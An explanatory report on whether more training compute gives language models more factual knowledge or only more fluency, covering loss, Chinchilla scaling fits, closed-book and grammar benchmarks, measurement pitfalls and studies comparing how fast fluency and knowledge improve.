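# Does more training compute give language models more factual knowledge, or only more fluency?

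## Background on training compute, fluency and factual knowledge

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that these predictions improve smoothly as developers use more computation in training, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. How much factual knowledge the extra computation adds is a separate question, because a model could in principle get better at producing sentences that are grammatical and natural but false, without learning more facts.

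### Pretraining, post-training and compute

What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The parameters start out random. The training software runs a passage through the model and measures how far off the predictions were, using the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more likely, and goes on to the next passage. This procedure treats facts the same way as grammar and spelling. All three are stored in the same parameters, and the model contains no separate table of facts that could be counted.

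This stage is pretraining. Post-training comes after it and shapes how the model answers and reasons, in large part through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. That is a reasonable first approximation, but post-training can change a model's scores a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining. Their general capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. These scores combine many kinds of task, so the gap does not measure factual knowledge, but it shows that a forecast based on pretraining alone can miss a large gain in capability.

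Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For pretraining there is a well-known shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as the prediction did, so four more. The shortcut leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage, which is a small share of the total unless passages are very long. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations more fully for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the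 shortcut.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N in the formula stands for the active parameters, those used for a given token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. The inactive parameters may still hold facts, so training compute can be a poor guide to such a model's knowledge capacity, the most factual information it can store.

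### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these (invented) probabilities to the words after the first:

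| Next token | Probability given | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss on this sentence is the average of the last column, 1.96. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.1. This means the model's uncertainty at each token is roughly the same as if seven tokens were equally likely.

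Now suppose that further training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss falls to 1.84. It would fall by the same amount if "Canberra" stayed at 0.5 and the probability of "capital" after "The" rose from 0.01 to 0.018, because either change multiplies one probability by 1.8. The first change makes the model more confident of a fact, while the second makes it slightly better at predicting what a sentence will be about. Knowledge is hard to forecast from the loss mainly because the loss is an average over tokens, so both changes lower it equally.

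Loss figures are also hard to compare between models from different developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score varies with the tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens), the training regimen and the data. It also depends heavily on the kind of text being tested. Measured in bits per byte, a version of the loss that does not depend on the tokenizer, one of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had a loss of 0.667 on web pages but only 0.337 on computer code.

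### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues and takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their results. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

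L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink slowly as the model and its training set grow. Ten times as many parameters cut the parameter term by a little over half, and ten times as many tokens cut the data term by a little under half.

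Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter term is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94.

If compute then increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This split follows the paper's main finding, that the two should grow in equal proportion to get the lowest loss at a given compute. The model then has about 221 billion parameters and is trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which brings the loss to about 1.86 and lowers perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.5.

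Ten times the compute lowers the loss only slightly because most of the 1.94 is E, which no amount of training removes. The tenfold increase removes a little under a third of the remaining 0.25 or so.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original training runs from the coloured dots of a published graph and fitted the same formula again. The published constants fitted these runs badly, partly because the exponent b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. An error in the fitting software's settings had also stopped the search for the best constants too early. At Chinchilla's scale, the corrected constants imply a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original constants implied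 about 70.

A further set of constants appears in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs while checking its own fitting method. The worked case comes out differently under each set:

| Constants | E | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times the compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
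| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.854 | 0.067 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 2.023 | 1.981 | 0.042 |

The four starting losses lie within about 5 percent of one another, but the largest fall in loss is 1.7 times the smallest. A forecast of what a larger run will add depends on the fall, so it is more uncertain than it looks from the starting losses alone. All four rows are also extrapolations. The largest models in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the 217 runs behind the last row each used less than 10^21 FLOP, several hundred times less than Chinchilla.

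Even so, the Chinchilla approach is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how such laws are estimated. Practice has moved further from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more text.

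### Fluency, factual knowledge and two expectations

Fluency means producing grammatical, coherent and stylistically fitting text, whether or not it is true. Factual knowledge means the ability to answer questions about particular facts correctly from the parameters alone, without search or documents; researchers measure it with closed-book tests. Compare two sentences:

- The capital of Australia is Canberra.
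- The capital of Australia is Sydney.

The sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same grammar and style, and both end with the name of a city. They are equally fluent, but only the first is true. A model that writes the second makes a factual error without making a language error.

One expectation is that a model's factual knowledge improves as its loss falls. The text it has to predict includes names, dates and places, and it cannot predict these well without having stored the facts. On this view, if loss falls smoothly with compute, scores on factual questions should rise smoothly too, and a developer could use a fitted curve to estimate the gain from training with ten times the compute.

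The other expectation is that more training compute improves fluency more than factual knowledge. Every sentence in the training data provides examples of grammar, but a particular fact may appear only a few times. Extra training could mostly improve predictions of phrasing and topic, as with the word "capital" above, and the average loss would still fall.

One difficulty with this second view is that fluency seems to have arrived early. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI associates fluent conversation with GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own source code. If models could already converse fluently then, later falls in loss must largely reflect some other improvement, which could be in factual knowledge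 but also in reasoning, programming or predicting where a document is heading.

An early comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues supports the view that factual knowledge improves along with fluency. They compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which had used about the same compute. Their published formula gives Gopher a loss about 0.06 higher, not much less than the effect of the tenfold increase above. With 64 example questions in the prompt, Chinchilla answered 35.5 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a closed-book test, against Gopher's 28.2 percent. On TriviaQA, another closed-book test, the scores were 72.3 and 61.3 percent. The gap was much smaller on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, where the scores were 80.8 and 79.2 percent. So a modest difference in loss accompanied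 a large difference in factual knowledge. But this is a single pair of models, and Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which presumably repeated many of the facts more often. The comparison therefore cannot show whether knowledge increases with lower loss or with more training text.

Whether factual knowledge improves along with loss matters to forecasters because they can estimate loss before anyone pays for the training run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for developers and a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has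 fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. Those measurements are on code, so they provide little direct evidence about knowledge of history or geography. If knowledge follows loss, a forecaster can use a planned compute budget to predict a model's score on factual questions, and can use past models to help estimate the error. If knowledge lags behind loss, the same calculation will overestimate that score, and a company that relied on it to do without search or a document store would get a model that writes well but is wrong more often than planned.

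## Measuring fluency and factual knowledge separately

Measuring fluency and factual knowledge separately shows whether extra training compute improves both or only fluency. No test separates the two perfectly, because every test relies on text the model produces or probabilities it assigns to text. But some tests come much closer than others, and several studies have used them to track both abilities in the same models.

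### Measures of fluency

Perplexity on general text is the easiest measure to obtain, because developers already compute the loss during training. It is also the least specific, because guessing the topic better can lower perplexity as much as knowing a fact better, as in the Canberra example. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) add in *BLiMP* that perplexity doesn't give a detailed picture of a model's grammar either.

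Their own test, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), covers grammar alone. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and in each pair only one sentence is grammatical:

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

Testers compute the probability the model gives to each whole sentence in a pair, which doesn't require the model to answer anything. They count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent. Extra length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not the grammar is right, so the two sentences in a pair have the same length and almost the same words.

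Linguists wrote templates for the pairs, and a program filled them in from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The results can be odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for implausible meanings and a lack of structural variety. The implausible meanings do little harm here because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so knowing about the world does not help a model choose between them. The lack of variety matters more, because a model could master 67 narrow patterns and still write badly.

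GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 81.5 percent on BLiMP, while individual people agreed with the answer key 88.6 percent of the time. Even a majority vote among 20 people matched the key on only 96.4 percent of pairs. The test can therefore show how a small model learns grammar, but very little improvement among models much better than GPT-2.

To measure coherence and style, researchers ask people or another language model to choose the better of two answers or to score an answer on a scale. These ratings cover everything a reader would notice, including things BLiMP leaves out. But a rater who does not know the subject may mistake a confident tone for accuracy, so an overall rating mixes fluency with apparent knowledge. Scoring clarity, engagement and factual accuracy separately reduces this problem.

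### Closed-book tests of factual knowledge

Four closed-book tests appear often in work on this subject:

| Test | Sample question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed? | Jack Higgins |
| Natural Questions | who plays the medical examiner on hawaii five-o? | Masi Oka |
| SimpleQA | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno |
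| SimpleQA Verified | What is the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format? | 33.7738 (33.7586 to 33.8022 also counts) |

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. It was originally a reading test, so it also includes about six documents per question in which a program can look for the answer. The closed-book version leaves the documents out. Quiz writers often put several clues into one question, and a single clue may be enough to answer it. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A model that knows only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City will get it right.

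Google researchers built Natural Questions, published in 2019, from questions people had typed into Google's search engine. Annotators looked for each answer in a Wikipedia article. Compared with quiz questions, these are closer to what ordinary users ask but less carefully worded.

SimpleQA is a harder test. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paid annotators to write its 4,326 questions, each with one answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed. They also required sources from at least two websites. The annotators who wrote the questions tried each one on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use it only if at least one model got it wrong.

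A separate model grades the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. The usual summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Models with similar F-scores can differ widely in how many questions they answer correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have F-scores of 28.3 and 28.2, but Claude answered 19.2 percent of all questions correctly and Gemini 27.8 percent. Claude declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions, and most of its answers to the rest were right. For forecasting knowledge, the percentage of all questions answered correctly is easier to interpret, provided the models are about equally likely to attempt an answer.

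SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one question per source document, which removed 1,231 questions, and then removed 431 near-duplicates. Next, they took out questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their content. They then balanced the topics and answer types, checked the answers against other sources, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Finally, they discarded the easiest remaining questions.

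When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions for SimpleQA Verified, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, which lowers those three models' scores in particular. With the same grader, GPT-4o trails the later o3 by 11.6 points on the original SimpleQA and by 17.0 points on SimpleQA Verified. Corrections to the answer key may also explain part of the increase. Because of the filter, a forecasting curve drawn from those three models to newer ones will tend to rise too steeply.

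A newer test, FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), also selects difficult questions, but on subjects that many users have shown interest in. Wikipedia must support every answer. Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen each fact. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to store or recall the fact than that its training data lacked it.

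### Why MMLU and GPQA mix knowledge with reasoning

Developers often report scores on two other tests, MMLU and GPQA, as evidence of what a model knows. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) dates from 2020 and covers 57 subjects. Students collected its nearly 16,000 questions from practice exams and other free material online. GPQA, from 2023, has 448 harder questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would help little. Both tests are multiple-choice, with four options per question.

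Many of these questions require a model to recall a fact and then use it, for example in a calculation or a comparison. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrieval, in which a model recalls information with little or no change, from reasoning, in which it combines or transforms information. They place tests on a continuum between the two and note that a high score on a science test does not show which ability produced it.

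A test that requires both knowledge and calculation can mislead a forecaster about how much knowledge a model has gained. Suppose every question needs one fact and one calculation, and offers four possible answers. A model knows the fact 60 percent of the time and can do the calculation 50 percent of the time, so it works out 30 percent of the answers. It guesses on the other 70 percent and gets a quarter of those right, for a total score of 47.5 percent. If further training raises the calculation rate to 80 percent but adds no facts, the model works out 48 percent of the answers and guesses another 13 percent correctly, so its score rises to 61 percent. A forecaster who treated the score as a measure of knowledge would report a gain of 13.5 points.

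SimpleQA Verified has much less of this problem. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to label its questions and found that 3.7 percent needed reasoning and 7.3 percent needed several steps. But closed-book scores depend on more than pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet o3 scores much higher on both versions of SimpleQA. Post-training and thinking (text a model generates to work through a question before answering) can apparently help a model recall facts it had already stored.

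### Evidence that fluency and knowledge grow at different rates

The clearest early comparison comes from Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021). In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, they tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of continuing a passage. They used three models for each of four amounts (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words), plus the standard RoBERTa-base model, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They tested grammar with BLiMP and factual knowledge with LAMA, a collection of more than 50,000 statements with a word missing, such as "Humphrey Cobb was a ___ and novelist" (screenwriter). A LAMA answer counted only if the model gave the correct word a higher probability than any other word.

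Because the tests have different scales, they fitted the same kind of curve to each:

P(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × e^(−α × n^β)

Here n is the number of training words, P₀ the score without training and P∞ the level that the score approaches. The constants α and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. On any test, dividing the gain so far by P∞ − P₀ gives the share of the possible improvement that a model has made.

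Most of the improvement on BLiMP came between 1 million and 100 million words. At 100 million, the models were within 9 points of human accuracy, and 300 times more text added only 6 points. On most LAMA tasks, scores rose fastest after 100 million words, and many were still rising at 30 billion. So within this range, the models learned most of their grammar before most of their factual knowledge.

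Two problems weaken the comparison. The smaller models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base also had news and web pages, so the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changed the kind of text as well as the amount. BLiMP also has a low ceiling, so its curve must eventually flatten, whereas LAMA scores were far from 100 percent throughout. But the ceiling cannot explain why LAMA scores rose so late, which is the more useful finding for a forecaster.

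In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) removed the difference in text by following a single model. They trained their own copy of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, for 1 million updates on 205 gigabytes of text, and tested about 62 saved versions along the way. Because the model's size was fixed, compute grew in proportion to the number of updates, so the experiment directly shows what the model gained from each part of the compute. The model reached 97 percent of its best BLiMP score after 36 percent of the training. It reached the same level after 20 percent on another set of language tests, which checked whether its internal representations contained features such as parts of speech. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than half of the training, and its scores were less steady.

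In a pilot run, the loss had begun to level off after 50,000 updates, 5 percent of the full length. A nearly flat loss curve therefore did not mean that the model had stopped learning facts.

The choice of text also affected factual knowledge more than any other ability. Liu and colleagues trained more copies of the model on 12 gigabytes each of Wikipedia, news and stories, and the copy trained on stories learned facts very slowly. Enlarging the Wikipedia sample from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference, even though LAMA draws heavily on Wikipedia. A 36-gigabyte mixture of all three sources did better. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed these differences.

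Both experiments used models several hundred times smaller than Chinchilla. Today's models have long since learned the grammar that BLiMP tests, so it is more relevant to compare their factual knowledge with the style of their whole answers.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how much a model's fluency and factual knowledge can differ. They further trained open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations with it. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

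Counts of stylistic features showed that the imitation had worked. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 percent of the time, and the imitation model 81 percent. A second answer from ChatGPT did so 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of the original model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98 percent of the imitation model's. But scores on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 20 to 15 percent for the one with 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

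The models had not necessarily forgotten anything, because Natural Questions requires an exact match with the expected answer, and a model that has learned to converse may phrase a fact differently. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the decline to a conflict between conversational training and the form of the test. When they trained models on 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, scores rose to 22 and 27 percent. That set was probably too small to have taught many of the facts in the test, so practice with the format must account for much of the gain. The experiment is strong evidence that style can improve a great deal without a gain in factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about larger pretraining runs, because the imitation data amounted to roughly a thousandth of the models' pretraining data.

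*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers continued pretraining each of eight Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, saving 18 versions along the way. Before testing each version, they averaged its parameters with those of the original model so that it could still follow instructions.

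They measured knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions, including the medical parts of MMLU in German. For the quality of free answers, GPT-5-mini compared each version's responses to 216 medical requests with those of the original model. They then fitted a levelling-off curve to each score and read off how much training it took to reach 90 percent of the total gain:

| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90 percent of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
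|---|---|---|
| Preference of GPT-5-mini | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word choice | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

Knowledge therefore took about twice as much compute as the ratings to make the same progress. The change in word choice is a useful check because measuring it requires no judge, only a comparison of how often each token appears in the answers before and after training. It settled almost as early as the ratings did.

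GPT-5-mini also scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. In the Qwen2.5 models, helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose quickly and then levelled off, while factuality kept rising until the end of training. This pattern was clearest in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the smallest model's scores hardly changed. In the Qwen3 models, all five scores changed much less.

The evidence that fluency and knowledge improve at different speeds is only suggestive. Ratings levelled off before accuracy in five of the six models with usable curves for both, and the statistical test gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-5-mini's factuality scores are also limited by its own medical knowledge, although they closely followed the multiple-choice results. Still, the result points in the same direction as the two RoBERTa studies, and it comes from much larger models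 and a broader measure of fluency. A developer who stopped training when the ratings stopped improving would have missed some gains in knowledge.

### How a measure fails, and how to notice

A test saturates when models score nearly as high as the test allows. Haas and colleagues consider TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated for leading models. On a saturated test, new models score within a point or two of one another, while still differing clearly on a harder test. A curve fitted to the saturated scores will flatten and wrongly predict no further gain in knowledge, because the test can no longer measure such gains.

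A test can also be too hard. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6 percent of SimpleQA correctly, which leaves little room to distinguish it from weaker models. Wei and colleagues anticipated this problem and replaced one of their four GPT-4 models with GPT-3.5 late in the project so that the test would include some easier questions.

It helps to calculate the sampling error before interpreting a small difference between scores. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 percent on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, this is 1.6 points, so a single score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the uncertainty is about 1.5 points either way.

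If a model's training data contain a test's questions, the model can learn the expected answers and score higher without a matching rise in general knowledge. TriviaQA is especially exposed because its questions were on public quiz sites before the test existed. The usual sign of a leak is a high score on the published questions and a clearly lower one on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Outsiders often cannot check the training data directly. Doll and colleagues could not rule out leaks because Qwen's developers have not disclosed their training data. The paper also notes that translating a test into German only partly solves the problem, since a model may carry an answer learned in one language over to another.

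Guessing inflates scores most on multiple-choice questions. If a model answers a share k of the questions from knowledge and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 62.5 percent then corresponds to 50 percent answered from knowledge, and this correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the options. Guessing inflates scores on open questions less, but it can still succeed. One question in Natural Questions is how many episodes the first season of the anime One Punch Man has, and a model could guess the answer, 12, because it is a common length for an anime season.

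Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps expose guesses. Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times and found that the answers a model gave most consistently were the most likely to be correct. A correct answer that appears in only a few of the 100 attempts is probably a lucky guess.

Errors in a test's answer key limit the score a model can reach. When a third annotator answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that the grader had made an error in 15 cases, and that the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. The other 28 came from faults in the test itself, an error rate of about 3 percent. One faulty question asked for the year in which an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had been there in two different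 years.

Answer keys also go out of date. Gudibande and colleagues reproduce a Natural Questions item about when the Los Angeles Dodgers last won the World Series, for which the listed answer is 1988. The Dodgers won again in 2020, so an up-to-date answer now counts as wrong.

Researchers usually find mistakes in an answer key when several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, or when someone checks a sample of the models' errors by hand. Such mistakes can change a model's score by as much as the difference between two models. When Haas and colleagues accepted a range of values for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

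Leaving search switched on distorts measurements of factual knowledge the most. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as web search, while the best F-score without them was 55.6. A sudden jump to above 90 percent is therefore a reason to check the test settings before attributing it to the training run. The tester can check the test log for calls to a search tool or, if there is no log, repeat a sample of the questions with all tools disabled.

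## Predicting knowledge scores from compute and loss

The Chinchilla law gives an estimate of a planned model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens. Predicting the model's score on factual questions from that loss is harder, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them contain factual information.

### Why the loss cannot count facts

In an invented example, 2 percent of the tokens in a text complete a hard fact, such as a surname or a date, and a model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.1. Further training raises the probability to 0.5 for half of these tokens and changes nothing else. The loss on each improved token falls by the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61. The improved tokens make up 1 percent of the text, so the average loss falls by only 0.016.

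This is a large gain in knowledge. If the model answered questions about these facts with the same probabilities, its score would rise from 10 to 30 percent. But the loss would fall just as far if the model learned none of the facts and instead made each of the other tokens about 1.7 percent more likely, perhaps by predicting topic or style better.

The same numbers limit how much learning facts can lower the loss. If the model predicted every hard fact in the text with certainty, the loss would fall by only 0.046. The published Chinchilla constants give a fall of 0.072 from training with ten times Chinchilla's compute, so in this case at least a third of the fall would have to come from better prediction of other tokens.

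In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give two more reasons why a model's loss on the answer to a question can differ from its average loss. First, some documents are harder to predict than others. Second, if the training data contain nothing like the question, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalizes, which may vary with the model's size.

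*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) shows how much a model's factual knowledge depends on which tokens it practises predicting. The researchers used T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text. The gaps normally fall anywhere, but the researchers continued training the 11-billion-parameter version on Wikipedia sentences in which the gaps covered only names and dates. They then tested it with no documents to consult, and its TriviaQA score rose from 50.1 to 60.5 percent. Going from 3 to 11 billion parameters had added only 6.7 points. Some of the 10.4-point gain may come from the extra Wikipedia text, but a forecast based on general loss would probably have missed most of it.

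### Closed-book scores by model size

The average loss could still be a useful guide if training improves the prediction of facts and of other tokens together. In that case knowledge scores should rise about as steadily as the loss falls. The early results for T5 and for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, are mostly consistent with this:

| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA (percent) | Natural Questions (percent) |
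|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 220 million | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| T5 | 770 million | 35.9 | 28.5 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 50.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-3 | 125 million | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3 | 760 million | 26.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 57.5 | 21.0 |
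| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2 | 29.9 |

Roberts and colleagues first trained T5 on sample questions from each test, which probably explains why the smallest T5 does much better than small versions of GPT-3. Each 3.5- to 4-fold increase in T5's size added about 7 points on TriviaQA and about 2 on Natural Questions.

The GPT-3 scores, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), come from models that had no such training and were instead given 64 example questions in the prompt. Neither score fell or suddenly jumped as model size increased. On TriviaQA, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 25 points up to 13 billion parameters, but only about 12 points beyond that. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute grew roughly in proportion to size. The gains may have slowed because the easier questions were running out, or because the largest model needed more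 text.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) covers more kinds of task. It compares Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that Chinchilla later outperformed, with the best of several smaller models of up to 7.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. Gopher scored more than 25% higher on 79 of the 152 tasks, higher by a smaller margin on 57, and the same or lower on 16. Scores rose most in medicine, science, technology, social sciences and the humanities. They rose least in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, although the smaller models were already fairly good at common sense.

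Results on FEVER, a fact-checking test, suggest that the gains came from knowing more facts. The larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones when they were given no documents. But they were no better at telling false claims from claims that the available evidence could not settle, a task that depends more on judging evidence than on knowledge.

Other abilities seemed to appear more suddenly. On RACE-h, a multiple-choice reading test for high-school students, models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2, 26.0 and 30.6 percent, hardly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 71.6 percent. The results include no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether the rise was sudden or steady. Either way, nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller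 models' scores.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested models on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Tasks where scores rose gradually as models grew often depended heavily on knowledge or memorization, while those where scores jumped often had several steps or a scoring rule that gave no credit for a partly correct answer.

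Knowledge scores may rise more smoothly than scores on multi-step tasks because a closed-book test contains thousands of separate facts, which a model learns at different times. The total score rises gradually even if each answer changes abruptly from wrong to right. By contrast, a five-step task fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 50 percent of the time, the model completes 3 percent of the tasks. At 80 percent per step it completes 33 percent, and at 95 percent it completes 77 percent. Steady improvement in the steps therefore produces a late, steep rise in the score.

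### Scores against loss

Model size is only an indirect guide to loss, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. Du and colleagues compared scores with loss directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a saved version about every 43 billion tokens. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 means that a lower loss always came with a higher score. On a Chinese closed-book test, it was −0.984.

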